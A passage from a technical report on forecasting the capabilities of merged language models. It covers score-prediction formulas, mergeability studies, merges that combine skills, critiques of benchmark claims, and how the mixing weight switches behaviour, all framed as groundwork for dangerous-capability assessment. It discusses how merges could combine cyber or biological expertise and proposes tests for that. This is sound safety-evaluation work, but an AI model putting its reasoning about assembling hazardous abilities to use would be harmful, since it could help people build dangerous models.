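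Mencattini and colleagues defend the assumption by saying that they are interested only in merges that improve performance. An assessor is also most interested in merges that improve performance on dangerous tasks, but can't identify them until someone has built and tested them. A forecast that is reliable only for successful merges doesn't help predict which merges will succeed.

### What linear abilities would imply

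Even if the assumption were exactly right, it wouldn't imply the first of the four claims about merges, that they score between their parents, or the claim that they never beat the best parent. The per-question limit would hold only under two conditions.

Take one question, and write x₁ and x₂ for the parents' log-odds of answering it. Suppose c₁ and c₂ are both non-negative and add up to 1. The merge's log-odds are then:

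a·(c₁γ₁ + c₂γ₂) − β = c₁(a·γ₁ − β) + c₂(a·γ₂ − β) = c₁x₁ + c₂x₂

The middle step works because c₁β + c₂β = β when the coefficients add up to 1. The merge's log-odds are therefore a weighted average of the parents' log-odds and can't exceed the higher of the two. Higher log-odds mean a higher probability, so the merge's predicted probability of success can't exceed the best parent's on any question. Averaged over all the questions, the merge's expected score can't exceed the per-question best-parent score.

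The merge can still beat both parents on the test as a whole. Suppose a test has two questions, and each parent is strong on one and weak on the other:

| | Parent A | Parent B | Even merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds on question 1 | 4 | −2 | 1 |
| Log-odds on question 2 | −2 | 4 | 1 |
| Chance of success on question 1 | 98% | 12% | 73% |
| Chance of success on question 2 | 12% | 98% | 73% |
| Expected score | 55% | 55% | 73% |

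Interpolating between the scores would give 55%, which is 18 points too low. The merge scores higher because equal changes in log-odds don't produce equal changes in probability. Falling from 4 to 1 on the strong question lowers the probability by only 25 percentage points, while rising from −2 to 1 on the weak question raises it by 61.

Changing the numbers reverses the result. If each parent has log-odds of 2 on its strong question and −4 on its weak one, both parents score 45%, but an even merge has log-odds of −1 on both questions and scores 27%. A forecast therefore depends on how badly the parents fail as well as how often.

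The earlier example of a 100-question test shows how much this matters. Both parents reliably answer 30 of the questions, parent A alone answers another 30, parent B alone answers another 20, and neither answers the last 20. Suppose a parent's log-odds are 4 on every question it reliably answers. The log-odds on the questions a parent usually misses vary across the table.

| Log-odds on missed questions | Chance of success on each | Parent A's score | Parent B's score | Even merge's score |
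|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 64% | 55% | 68% |
| −4 | 2% | 60% | 50% | 55% |
| −6 | 0.2% | 59% | 49% | 43% |

The parents' scores hardly change between the last two rows, but the merged model's score falls by 12 points. In the top row, the merged model beats both parents because they often come close on the questions they miss. An assessor who recorded only whether each question was usually answered correctly would have identical records for all three cases.

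Ten attempts at a task are often too few to distinguish a parent with a 2% chance of success from one with a 0.2% chance. The first fails all ten 82% of the time, and the second does so 98% of the time. Ten failures therefore leave the forecast very uncertain. Item response theory can reduce this uncertainty by using the parents' results on easier tasks, but only if the same abilities determine success on the easier and harder tasks.

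### When the coefficients don't add up to 1

The per-question limit depends on both conditions for the coefficients. Coefficients of 1 and 1, for example, add up to 2. Suppose each parent's ability contributes 1 to a question with difficulty 3:

- Each parent's log-odds are 1 − 3 = −2, a 12% chance of success.
- The merge's log-odds are 1 + 1 − 3 = −1, a 27% chance.

The merge is more than twice as likely to succeed as either parent because its parents' abilities add up while the difficulty counts only once. If every question on the test were like this one, the merge's score on the whole test would exceed the per-question limit.

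A negative coefficient can raise the merged model's predicted score above the better parent's, even if the coefficients sum to 1. With c₁ = 1.5 and c₂ = −0.5, parents with log-odds of 0 and −2 give a merged model with predicted log-odds of 1. Its predicted chance of success is 73%, compared with 50% for the better parent.

When the merging weights don't add up to 1, the forecast also depends on where the zero of the ability scale is set, which is arbitrary. Suppose each parent has ability 1 and the task has difficulty 3, so each parent's log-odds of success are 1 − 3 = −2. If the merge adds the parents' abilities at full weight, its log-odds are 1 + 1 − 3 = −1, or a 27% chance of success. Adding 3 to both abilities and to the difficulty leaves each parent's log-odds at 4 − 6 = −2, but changes the merge's to 4 + 4 − 6 = 2, or an 88% chance. Both sets of numbers fit the parents equally well,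 so we can't tell from the parents' results alone which forecast is right.

Measuring each parent's ability as a change from the base model would remove this ambiguity. If x₀ is the base model's log-odds, a forecast that mirrors task arithmetic is:

merge's log-odds = x₀ + λ(x₁ − x₀) + λ(x₂ − x₀)

If the base model has log-odds of −4 and both parents have −2, λ = 0.5 gives a forecast of −2, the same as the parents. With λ = 1 the forecast is 0, which is a 50% chance of success, although each parent has only a 12% chance. The forecast depends on the base model's score, which is another reason to test the base model alongside the parents. MERGE³ doesn't test this version of the forecast, so its accuracy is unknown.

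Mixing weights that sum to one don't guarantee ability coefficients that sum to one. An even average has mixing weights of 0.5 and 0.5, but the coefficients that best fit its answers could be 0.8 and 0.7. Real merges sometimes answer questions that neither parent could, as Ueda and colleagues' finance merge did. One such answer could be luck, but if a merge does this reliably, its abilities can't be a weighted average of its parents' abilities under this model. The per-question limit follows from assuming that they are, which an assessor can't establish by checking the merge recipe.

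Crisostomi suggests a measurement that shows how close real merges come to this limit. The negative transfer rate is the share of questions that at least one parent got right but the merge gets wrong:

negative transfer rate = (questions a parent got right and the merge got wrong) / (questions a parent got right)

In the 100-question example, the parents together answer 80 questions. If the merge misses 20 of those, its miss rate is 25% and it scores 60%, plus any questions it answers that neither parent could. On translated school mathematics problems, merges that MERGE³ found by search had substantially lower miss rates than ordinary SLERP, TIES and task-arithmetic merges in every language tested. Careful tuning may therefore bring a merge much closer to the per-question limit than default settings do. An assessor who estimates the miss rate from default merges would underestimate the capabilities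 of a carefully tuned one.

### Predicting which merges keep their parents' skills

Two studies from 2026 try to predict how well merging will preserve what the parents learned. Their predictions use the models' weights and internal workings, or what the base model knew beforehand, instead of combining the parents' scores.

Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mergeability*, fine-tuned copies of an image model for 20 tasks and merged all 190 possible pairs using five merge rules. They did this for two versions of the model. For each pair, they divided the merged model's accuracy on each of the two tasks by that of the parent trained for it, then averaged the two ratios. They then looked for measurements of the parents that would predict this average.

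The 28 measurements tested include the distance between the parents' task vectors, the similarity of their internal responses to the same images, and the similarity of their gradients. A gradient shows how to change a model to reduce its error most quickly. The predicted score is a weighted sum of the measurements, with the weights chosen to maximise its correlation with the real results.

To check whether the method would work on new tasks, they left out all 19 pairs involving one task, fitted the formula to the other 171 and predicted the missing 19, repeating this for each task. TSV, which reduces overlap between the parents' task vectors before adding them, was the easiest merge rule to predict overall. Its average correlations on the held-out tasks were 0.627 for one version of the model and 0.692 for the other. Plain averaging was slightly more predictable on the second version, at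 0.699, but less so on the first, at 0.589. Task arithmetic and TIES had correlations of only about 0.45 on the first version.

A correlation of 0.627 explains only about 39% of the variation in results. The method is also much better at ranking merges than at predicting their accuracy. When Zhou and colleagues fitted the formula to the actual accuracy figures, the average correlation across the five rules fell from 0.544 to 0.147 on the first version of the model.

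Gradient measurements were the most useful. Pairs with similar gradients tended to merge better under every rule, and removing these measurements reduced the average correlation by 0.149 and 0.131 on the two versions. Other measurements predicted success for only some rules. For example, one measure of how similarly the parents respond to the same images had a correlation of 0.572 with success for TSV merges but −0.083 for TIES merges. So an assessor who doesn't know the merge rule can't rely on a single formula.

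The predicted score is also an average over two tasks, so a merge that keeps all of one parent's skill and 60% of the other's scores 80%, regardless of which parent's skill is fully kept. If only one parent has a dangerous capability, the assessor needs to predict how much of that capability survives. The average could be low even if the merge keeps the dangerous skill and loses the harmless one.

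Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Will it Merge?*, measured each parent separately. They worked with adapters and defined an adapter's mergeability as its average success on its own task after repeated merges with randomly chosen others:

mergeability = (success in merge 1 + … + success in merge N) / N

In their main experiment, they asked a small Llama model 1,931 multiple-choice questions about people, places and other subjects, with eight options each. It got 824 wrong. For each of these, they trained a separate adapter on the relevant Wikipedia page, which corrected the answer in 639 cases. They then merged each successful adapter with others to see whether the corrected answer survived. Some adapters kept their answers in every merge and others in none, and both outcomes were more common than expected by chance.

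The base model's existing ability was the best predictor of whether a correction survived merging. Corrections survived more often if the base model had given the right answer almost as high a probability as its most likely wrong answer. The size of an adapter's weight changes was almost unrelated to survival, with correlations of about 0.1. In a second experiment with 81 language tasks, adapters also did better after merging on tasks where the base model had been more accurate. This is weaker evidence, because a merged model that lost everything the adapter had learned would still have the base model's ability.

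Rahamim and colleagues conclude that an adapter's mergeability depends mainly on the adapter itself, not on its partners. They took adapters that had kept their answers in every earlier merge and combined them with partners of high, medium and low mergeability, and their success was nearly the same at all three levels. However, these adapters had already kept their answers when merged with random partners, so the result is weaker evidence about adapters that do so in only some merges.

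Zhou and colleagues dispute the conclusion. In their experiments, success depended on both the partner and the merge rule, and they note that Rahamim and colleagues studied only adapters and relied mainly on one rule. The two groups also measured different things: Rahamim and colleagues followed a single fact or task through many merges, while Zhou and colleagues tested how well two image models keep both of their skills. The partner clearly mattered for Zhou and Rodolà's harmful adapter, whose effect nearly vanished when it was merged with a harmless partner. An assessor can reasonably treat the base model's knowledge as a warning sign, but shouldn't assume that an adapter that loses its skill in one merge will lose it in all of them.

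For hazardous knowledge, this suggests checking how much probability the base model gives to correct answers, even on questions it gets wrong. If the base model is already close to answering correctly, a parent's fine-tuning may be enough to produce correct answers, and that improvement may survive merging. The experiment covered isolated facts and small adapters, so it doesn't show whether the same is true of long procedures or of a parent with extensive additional training in biology.

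### From ordinary tests to dangerous capabilities

These studies validated their methods on science and mathematics questions, trivia, language tasks and image recognition, not on dangerous capabilities. The closest match is GPQA, which includes graduate-level biology and chemistry questions. On GPQA, the simple average of the parents' scores had a correlation of 0.433 with the merged models' actual scores. A forecast for WMDP or a simulated cyberattack would be an extrapolation from these results.

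Applying the methods to those tests would also take some work. MERGE³ needs a record of each model's answers to each question for many models, which it gets from a public leaderboard. A private test of weapons knowledge has no such public record, so the assessor would have to run many models on it first. MERGE³'s formula also doesn't account for guessing. Blind guessing on WMDP gives a success rate of 25%, or log-odds of about −1.1. An assessor who used the formula unchanged could mistake lucky guesses for partial knowledge and forecast a capable merged model from two parents that lack the knowledge. Versions of item response theory that include a minimum success rate for guessing would reduce this problem.

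Hands-on tasks are even harder to forecast because a cyberattack test may have only a few dozen tasks, many of which no parent completes. The forecast depends most on how close the parents came to completing those tasks, and a failure gives little information about that. Partial credit for completed steps would help, but only if the assessor forecasts each step separately and then combines the forecasts, because a forecast for whole attacks could miss that two parents are good at different steps.

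To validate a method properly, an assessor would have to record forecasts for a varied set of merges before building them, then run the same dangerous-capability tests on every parent and merge. The assessor should report the largest underestimate as well as the average error. An average error of 5 points might be acceptable when choosing a model for mathematics homework, but a single merge that scores 20 points above its forecast could cross a safety threshold.

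## Testing for skills that need something from each parent

In 2024, researchers at Sakana AI merged three models and tested the result on mathematics problems written in Japanese. The best parent solved 30.0% of them, and the merged model solved 52.0%. Interpolating between the parents' scores would have predicted about 19%. The problems are a composite task, which requires several skills at once or in sequence. A model has to both understand Japanese and do mathematics, and each parent was good at only one of these.

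Many dangerous tasks also need more than one skill. Breaking into a network takes knowledge of its weaknesses and skill with software tools, and a model could easily have one without the other. An assessor who finds every parent weak at the whole task therefore needs to know when a merge could combine the parents' skills. Crisostomi treats combining skills as an established use of merging, and gives the example of merging a coding model with a Japanese model to get one that codes in Japanese. Song and Zheng describe the usual test, in which the merge and each parent are given new tasks that need several skills at once, to see whether the merge beats every parent. But a merge can pass that test for quite different reasons.

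### Sakana AI's Japanese mathematics merge

In *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*, Akiba, Shing and colleagues (2024) started with three fine-tunes of the base model Mistral 7B. Shisa Gamma is a Japanese-language model, while WizardMath and Abel are English-language mathematics models. Each model had one attempt at each of 250 school problems translated into Japanese.

| Model | Problems solved |
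|---|---|
| Mistral 7B (base) | 2.0% |
| Shisa Gamma (Japanese) | 9.6% |
| WizardMath (mathematics) | 18.4% |
| Abel (mathematics) | 30.0% |
| TIES merge, standard settings | 4.4% |
| DARE-TIES merge, standard settings | 35.2% |
| DARE-TIES merge, settings found by search | 52.0% |

The search adjusted the mixing weight of each of the three parents and the share of each parent's weight changes to keep. The CMA-ES algorithm generated a small batch of recipes, built the merges and tested them on 1,069 other translated problems. It then generated new recipes close to the best ones and repeated this for 1,000 trials. Akiba and colleagues ran the highest-scoring merge on the 250 test problems. Because the search never used those 250, picking the best of 1,000 recipes didn't inflate the 52.0% score.

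With 250 problems, each score has a standard error of about 3 points, so luck can't explain a 22-point lead over the best parent, though it could explain the 5-point lead of the DARE-TIES merge with standard settings. The TIES merge did worse than all three parents, so an assessor who built only that one would have concluded that merging had damaged the parents' mathematical skills.

The search found three similar mixing weights that added up to nearly 2, so the merge overshot every average of its parents. The overshoot mattered little, since the merge still scored 50.0% when Akiba and colleagues repeated the search with the weights rescaled to a fixed total. Limiting a prediction to merges that don't overshoot would probably not have made it correct.

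The result was also fairly robust to a poor choice of parents. Adding eight irrelevant models to the search, including an Arabic one and a biomedical one, lowered the score to 40.8%, still well above the best parent's score. In a second experiment with two larger models descended from Llama 2, the parents scored 13.2% and 8.0%, and the merge found by the search scored 31.2%.

The search required more than a million answers, which was feasible because software can mark a school mathematics answer instantly. Software can also mark simulated cyberattacks, but a single attempt takes far longer. It cannot mark laboratory work. Someone searching for a dangerous merge might have to use quicker, easier tasks instead and hope that the gains carried over.

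### A new skill or two existing skills joined

The parents scored low partly because of how their answers were marked. An answer counted as correct only if the final number was right and a language detector identified the reasoning as Japanese. A model that solved a Japanese problem correctly but explained the solution in English got no credit.

WizardMath solves 83.2% of problems from the same collection in English. It was already much better at the mathematics than the merge, and its 18.4% in Japanese mostly reflects trouble with the language. Akiba and colleagues examined a related model, made by stacking layers from the two Llama 2 parents instead of combining their weights. The mathematics parent had reasoned correctly through some of the problems this model newly solved, but in English. On others, the parent had written in Japanese but misunderstood the problem or made a reasoning mistake.

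The gap also shrinks under a different test procedure. Akiba and colleagues tested the same models on the same Japanese problems using a standard set of Japanese tests, which has different prompts. The parents scored 29.6%, 38.8% and 28.0%, and the searched merge scored 50.0%, so its lead over the best parent was 11 points instead of 22. An assessor who gave the parents prompts that suited them would have been less surprised by the merge.

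It isn't clear whether the merge's 52.0% exceeded the per-question best-parent score. That score is between 30.0%, which Abel achieved alone, and 58.0%, the sum of the three parents' scores, which would require that no two parents solved the same problem. Akiba and colleagues point to several problems that the merge solved and every parent failed, but each parent had only one attempt, and reasoning in English was not accepted.

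The best evidence that the merge involved more than a change of language is a question about Setsubun, a Japanese festival, which required knowing the festival's date and doing a calculation. Only the merge answered it correctly, and WizardMath failed even with an English translation. An English mathematics model may never have learned the date. This single example was chosen to illustrate the method, but it resembles the case an assessor would worry about, in which one parent supplies specialised knowledge and another supplies the ability to use it.

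The merge seems to have joined two existing skills. That wouldn't make a dangerous ability any less harmful, but it does make the result easier to anticipate. An assessor who had tested WizardMath in English would have known that it could do the mathematics and lacked only the language.

Training one parent on the search problems was less effective than merging. Akiba and colleagues fine-tuned each parent on the same 1,069 problems, and the best result was 43.2%. An assessor who used that result as a ceiling would have underestimated the merge by almost 9 points.

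### Combining mathematics and code

In *LoRA Soups*, Prabhakar, Li and colleagues (2024) tested another pair of skills by training two adapters for the base model Llama 7B, one on mathematics problems and one on general programming. The test, GSM-Hard, consists of 1,319 school maths problems with unusually awkward arithmetic. A model can avoid doing the arithmetic itself by writing a short program for the computer to run, which requires both working out how to solve the problem and writing working code.

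The base model solved 5.91% of the problems, the code adapter 8.04% and the mathematics adapter 14.18%. The merge solved 21.11%, and a single adapter trained on both sets of data solved 18.8%. Merging therefore did at least as well as joint training, though the difference is small enough to be chance. The jointly trained model also often failed to write a program, while the merges wrote one more than 99% of the time.

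The merging method, which Prabhakar and colleagues call CAT, gives each adapter a separate mixing weight in every layer. They set those weights by training briefly on a small sample of the parents' data. This makes CAT a borderline case of merging, although the training changes only the mixing weights and not the adapters. The merge did worse when they fixed every mixing weight at one half.

They also argue that at least 5% of the problems were ones that neither parent could solve. The code adapter solved 2.13 points more than the base model, and the mathematics adapter 8.27 points more. If neither adapter lost any problem that the base could already solve, the parents together solved at most:

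5.91 + 2.13 + 8.27 = 16.31%

The merged model's score of 21.11% is 4.8 points higher, or about 63 problems. But fine-tuning often damages some existing abilities while improving others. Without the assumption, the two parents could together have solved up to 8.04 + 14.18 = 22.22% of the problems, so the merged model may not have solved any that both parents failed. A list of the problems each model solved would show whether it did, and an assessor making the same argument about a dangerous task should publish one.

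In another experiment, closer to hazardous knowledge, they merged an adapter trained on biology textbooks with one trained to answer questions about a passage of text. On 200 questions about biomedical research, GPT-4, as judge, ranked the merge above both parents and every other method compared. The question-answering adapter was far better than the textbook one, so most of the merge's ability came from knowing how to answer, with the biology adding to it. But the questions came with the relevant passage, so the models didn't have to recall the facts.

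Prabhakar and colleagues focused on pairs of skills. They also ran a small test with three "skills", each a different way of formatting the same task, and every merge did worse than joint training. This is weak evidence about merging many parents, but it gives no reason to expect a merge to handle many skills as well as it handles two.

### Questions that every parent failed

A more direct test for new abilities is to collect the questions that every parent gets wrong and count how many the merge gets right. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Model Merging to Evolution*, did this with a method called MERGEvolve. They fine-tuned a small Gemma 2 model for ten areas, such as coding and reasoning, and merged the ten experts. Then they repeatedly added random noise to the merge's weights, tested the noisy copies and moved the weights in the directions that had helped.

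| Test | Share of the questions all ten experts failed that the final model got right | What blind guessing would give |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-C (school science) | 13.95% | about 25% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 9.46% | 25% |
| MMLU-Pro (harder general knowledge) | 7.81% | about 10% |
| DROP (reasoning about a passage) | 6.32% | close to 0% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 2.26% | close to 0% |

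Wang and colleagues interpret these figures as evidence of abilities that the experts lacked. On the three multiple-choice tests, though, random guessing would have scored higher. A model can score below chance here because all ten experts got these questions wrong, and a model derived from them will often choose the same wrong answer. The figures for those tests may still reflect some real improvement, but they can't establish it.

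Guessing is not a problem on MATH, where the model has to produce the answer itself, but the comparison still lacks a second attempt by the experts. Suppose each expert has a 2.26% chance of solving a problem. About 80% of the time, all ten will fail it and it will go on the list of problems that every expert failed. Any one of them would still have a 2.26% chance on a second try, which is the same as the final model's success rate. The same applies to DROP. If each expert has a 6.32% chance of answering a question correctly, all ten will fail it about half the time.

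The number of questions is also small. The best expert solved 14.3% of the 1,000 MATH problems, leaving at most 857 that no expert solved, and 2.26% of 857 is about 19 problems. Wang and colleagues report no comparison with guessing or with repeated attempts by the experts.

Even a convincing result would reveal little about merging, because selecting useful noise is a form of training that adds weight changes found in none of the parents. The comparison also leaves out the base model's score. With the settings that Wang and colleagues list, their formula shrinks the experts' changes by a factor of more than 100,000, which would make the starting merge almost identical to the base model. If the formula and settings are as printed, some of the "new" abilities may be ones that the base model already had and the experts lost.

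An earlier method, *Model Swarms* (2024), solved a much larger share of the questions that all the starting models had failed, between 36.0% and 53.5%. But it counted a question as solved if at least one model in the final group got it right, so lucky guesses could inflate the figures, as they can inflate the per-question limit. The figures also describe a group of models, whereas a person usually runs one merge and doesn't know which model in a group is right.

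### A gain of about one question

The merge with the most impressive headline score is Darwin-27B-Opus, built by the South Korean company VIDRAFT. *Darwin Family* (Kim, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports that it scored 86.9% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. One parent, Qwen3.5-27B, scored 85.5%. The other, a version of Qwen3.5-27B fine-tuned on reasoning produced by Claude Opus 4.6, scored 86.2%. A model made by simply averaging the two parents' weights scored 86.1%.

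The gain over the better parent is 0.7 points, and each question is worth 0.5 points, so the merge got about one more question right. The standard error of a score of 86.9% on 198 questions is:

√(0.869 × 0.131 / 198) = 0.024, or 2.4 points

It is about 3.4 points for the difference between two models tested separately. Comparing the models question by question would reduce this, because they faced the same questions and presumably agreed on most, but a lead of one question would still hardly be meaningful. Kim and colleagues report margins of only 0.4 points for averages over 30 runs, but those margins cover the randomness of rerunning the model on the same 198 questions, not whether the merged model would beat its parent on a different 198.

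A bigger problem with the score is that the developers had the merge retry only the questions it had got wrong. According to the model's download page, FINAL-Bench's *Darwin 27B Opus*, the merge first got 148 of the 198 questions right, or 74.7%. The developers then reran the other 50, taking a majority vote over eight answers, with an extra round when the vote was close. This corrected 24 of them and raised the score to 172, or 86.9%.

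Retrying only the wrong answers cannot lower the score, and it requires knowing which answers are wrong. Blind guessing on the 50 retries would have added about 12 correct answers and raised the score to 81%. The page lists the parent's score as 85.5% and doesn't describe any retries for it. Kim and colleagues write that they tested all the models in the same way, but that seems inconsistent with the procedure on the page. A later model in the series, *Darwin 28B Opus*, also got 148 right at first, and reached 166 after its own retries.

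Other tests offer somewhat better support for Darwin. The merge beat both parents on eight of the nine tests that Kim and colleagues report, with the largest margin, 3.9 points, on school science questions. Noise alone would be unlikely to produce that pattern. However, the developers chose the final merge by testing candidates on reasoning benchmarks, which favours models that scored well on those benchmarks by luck.

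Even a solid gain wouldn't make this a test of combined skills. Both parents already score about 86% on GPQA Diamond, so a high score doesn't require anything from one parent that the other lacks. Kim and colleagues accept that merging can't recover a skill or an area of knowledge that both parents lack.

### An ability that merging did not assemble

Zhou and Rodolà's activation-oracle experiment is the clearest case of a merge falling well short of joint training. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. An activation oracle is a second model that takes these activations as input and answers questions about them in ordinary language. Researchers use oracles to look for information that a model has stored but doesn't output.

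Zhou and Rodolà took two published oracles, both adapters for the base model Qwen3-8B. One had been trained to answer yes-or-no questions about activations, and the other to answer questions about the instructions a model had been given. A third oracle had been trained on both tasks together. The test was the earlier task of extracting a concealed word, which none of the oracles had been trained on. They left out prompts for which the base model alone revealed the word.

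| Oracle | Secret words named |
|---|---|
| Either parent | at most 9.5% |
| Merges of the two parents | 6.2% to 12.6% |
| Jointly trained oracle | 23.7% |

The merges used a range of mixing weights and several rules, including task arithmetic and TIES. The best merge was the simplest, an equal mix of the two parents, but it was only 53% as successful as the jointly trained oracle. On the yes-or-no questions, which one parent had trained for, its advantage over chance was 84% of the oracle's.

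Zhou and Rodolà give a geometric reason. Think of each task vector as an arrow. Every weighted sum of two arrows lies in the flat plane that contains them both, so no choice of mixing weights can reach a point outside that plane. They looked for the point in the plane closest to the jointly trained oracle by choosing α and β to minimise:

‖τ_joint − ατ₁ − βτ₂‖²

This is the squared distance between the joint oracle's task vector and the weighted sum. For example, if the parents' task vectors point along the first two of three directions and the joint oracle's is (1, 1, 2), its squared length is 1 + 1 + 4 = 6. Merges can match only the first two entries, which contribute 2 of the 6, so they can't reproduce the other two thirds of the squared length.

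The closest point accounted for 37% of the squared length for the real oracles and 30% for a similar set built on Gemma 2. The remaining 63% to 70% of what joint training had changed was outside the plane. Allowing different mixing weights in each part of the network raised the share that merging could reach by only 3 percentage points. The parents' arrows were almost at right angles, so the shortfall didn't come from their changes cancelling each other out.

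Zhou and Rodolà then tested the two pieces of the joint oracle separately. The piece in the plane named 9.7% of the secret words. The piece outside it named none on its own but accounted for more than half of the joint oracle's success.

The geometry explains why merging couldn't reproduce this joint oracle. It doesn't prove that no merge could do the task, because very different weights can produce the same ability. Being closer to the oracle also didn't guarantee a better score, since the closest point in the plane scored 9.7% and the equal mix scored 12.6%. TIES merges can also leave the plane, because TIES decides separately for each weight which parent's change to keep.

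The evidence for a ceiling therefore comes only from the merges that Zhou and Rodolà built, and they didn't run a search like Sakana AI's. With standard settings, Sakana AI's Japanese mathematics merge would have looked like a failure or a slight improvement. A long search might find a better oracle here too, although results that never exceeded 12.6% across so many mixing weights don't suggest that it would reach 24%. The experiment also covers only adapters.

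### Which composite tasks merging can unlock

The table compares the three most informative experiments. The fourth column gives the best result from training a model on the relevant data, and the last shows how the parents did when the task didn't require all the skills at once.

| Task | Best parent | Best merge | Best result from training | Evidence that a parent already had a main part of the skill |
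|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics in Japanese (Akiba and colleagues) | 30.0% | 52.0% | 43.2% | WizardMath solves 83.2% in English |
| Hard arithmetic with code (Prabhakar and colleagues) | 14.2% | 21.1% | 18.8% | The mathematics adapter solves 55% with easier numbers |
| Naming secret words (Zhou and Rodolà) | 9.5% | 12.6% | 23.7% | None reported |

Merging worked well when the parents already had the skills a task required and those skills were separated by something ordinary, such as the language of the problem or the need to write a program. It worked poorly when no one could identify a part of the task that either parent had mastered. For example, naming a concealed word doesn't obviously split into answering yes-or-no questions and describing instructions, and the ability seems to have come from training on both together.

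*Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (Zhao, Kaur and colleagues, 2024) helps explain the difference, because it found that models have to learn how to combine skills. Models were asked to write a short passage that displayed one or more language skills, such as a certain kind of reasoning or a certain kind of inference about other people. Llama 2 13B succeeded on 46% of passages with one skill and 4% of passages with three. Training on passages that each showed a single skill raised its success rate to 87% with one skill, but only to 5% with three.

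By contrast, training on passages that combined up to three skills raised the model's success rate with three skills to 37%. The model was trained on combinations of literary and rhetorical skills but tested on combinations of other kinds, such as logic and common sense, so it had apparently learned something general about combining skills. If that is right, merging two parents that can each do one part of a task may produce a model that can do both parts but can't combine them, unless a parent or the base model can already combine skills of that sort.

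That condition is much easier to meet now than in 2024. GPT-4 could combine five or six of these skills reasonably well when small models struggled with three, and current open-weight models are far more capable than the Llama 2 model in the experiment. If the parents are fine-tunes of a strong modern base model, an assessor should assume that the base model can connect ordinary skills and that the merge may be able to use any part a parent has mastered.

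The composite tasks that merging can plausibly unlock are therefore those where at least one parent is strong at each part and connecting the parts is routine. These conditions would hold if a capable general-purpose agent were merged with a model that has extensive knowledge of software vulnerabilities but uses tools badly, or if a good tutor were merged with a model that has deep biological knowledge but explains it poorly. Merging is much less likely to supply a fact missing from the base model and every parent, or an ability that has appeared only after joint training.

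This rule of thumb is based on a few small models doing harmless tasks, and it can fail in both directions. A merge of two strong parents can be useless, like the TIES merge that scored 4.4%. And a parent that seems to lack a skill the task needs may only have been tested in the wrong format. WizardMath would have seemed to lack one if nobody had tested it in English.

### A matching test for a dangerous task

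To find out whether merging can assemble a dangerous ability, an assessor would need a task whose parts can be scored separately, and parents with opposite strengths. One parent might have specialist knowledge and the other skill at using tools over many steps. Harmless stand-ins would be enough to begin with, such as a simulated company network or the troubleshooting of a routine laboratory procedure. The base model, the parents and the merges would all take four tests:

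1. The first part of the task alone, such as questions about the specialist knowledge.
2. The second part alone, such as operating the tools when the instructions already include the knowledge.
3. The whole task, with no help.
4. The whole task, with the first part's answer supplied at the moment the model needs it.

The last two tests help show whether a merged model lacks a skill or has it but fails to use it. Suppose a merge scores 70% on the first part and 75% on the second. If success on the two parts is independent, it should complete about 52% of whole tasks. If it completes only 15%, but 75% when given the answer to the first part, then it has the knowledge but fails to use it on the whole task. A better prompt or a little training might fix that, so the 15% shouldn't reassure the assessor much.

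Parents that score low on the whole task can still score high on its parts, as in the two-step attack discussed earlier. When marking the parts, the assessor should accept a correct answer in any language or layout and record separately whether the model followed the format. Otherwise the parents may look weak for the same reason that WizardMath did. The assessor should also count refusals separately.

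The assessor should rerun the parents on every task that they all failed at first. Any search for the best recipe has to use different tasks from the final test. A few merges with standard settings would not show that merging can't produce the ability, because those settings fell far short in Sakana AI's experiment.

The number of tasks determines how small a gain the test can detect. An assessor needs about 90 tasks for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success rate from 30% to 50% at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a rise from 30% to 35% takes well over 1,000. Running the same tasks on both models reduces these numbers somewhat. A hands-on cybersecurity test with a few dozen tasks could reveal a jump like the one in Japanese mathematics but would miss gains of a few points.

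To measure how much merging adds to the risk, the assessor should also test the parents as a team, using a simple program that sends each part of a task to the stronger model. Anyone who can download two models can already run both and pass work between them, for instance by having one translate a problem and the other solve it. If the team completes as many tasks as the best merge, the danger already existed when the second parent was released, and refusing to merge the models would not remove it. If the merge does much better, the assessments of the parents missed something that only a test of the merge can reveal.

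## Testing how the mixing weight and merge rule change behaviour

An assessor who builds a single merge of two parents has tested only one of an unlimited number of combinations of mixing weight and merge rule. A few more tests would be enough to predict behaviours that change gradually between combinations, but they could miss behaviours that appear or disappear when the mixing weight changes by a few hundredths.

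### Moving from V3-0324 to DeepSeek-R1

In *Assembly of Experts*, Klagges, Dahlke and colleagues (2025) varied the mixing weight between R1 and V3-0324, two models with 671 billion parameters each. Both descend from DeepSeek-V3, made by the Chinese developer DeepSeek. R1 writes out its reasoning between an opening and a closing marker before it answers, while V3-0324 answers without these markers.

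For each merge, Klagges and colleagues averaged its scores on a mathematics contest and a conversation test, and measured how long its answers were. They also forced every answer to begin with the opening marker and counted how often the closing marker followed.

The average score tended to rise smoothly with R1's share, but the closing marker appeared abruptly. Merges with an R1 share of 0.504 or more usually wrote it, and those with less generally didn't. Answer length also rose steeply near one half. An even merge and one with 51% of R1 could therefore look like different kinds of model, although their weights are almost identical.

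Gradual changes inside a model can produce a switch this sharp. As a made-up example, suppose V3-0324's log-odds of writing the marker are −50, R1's are +50, and a merge's log-odds change linearly with R1's share. At an R1 share of 0.45, the merge's log-odds are −5, which is a 0.7% chance of writing the marker. At 0.55, they are +5, which is a 99.3% chance. Other all-or-nothing choices, such as whether to use a tool, could switch in the same way.

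The switch also depends on which weights the merge combines. Most layers of these models contain 256 specialised blocks called routed experts, eight of which are used for each word fragment. When Klagges and colleagues averaged only the experts and kept everything else from V3-0324, the marker still appeared at about the same share, but the answers were much shorter. Using R1's experts without averaging them produced a model that scored about as well as R1 and wrote about 40% less. A description of a merge is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which weights were mixed as well as the proportion.

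None of the merges they tested was broken. This makes it easier for developers to search for a good merge, and would also help someone searching for a dangerous one. Other pairs of parents are more sensitive to the mixing weight. *Rethinking Heterogeneous LLM Merging* (2026) covers parents of different sizes, which need extra steps to match up their weights. With one method, performance collapsed unless one parent had a share above 0.9. But the best merge of a 14-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model with a 32-billion-weight one averaged 75.3%, above both parents (70.4% and 74.2%). Someone who tried only an even mix of such parents could wrongly conclude that merging them achieves nothing.

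### The switch falls in different places

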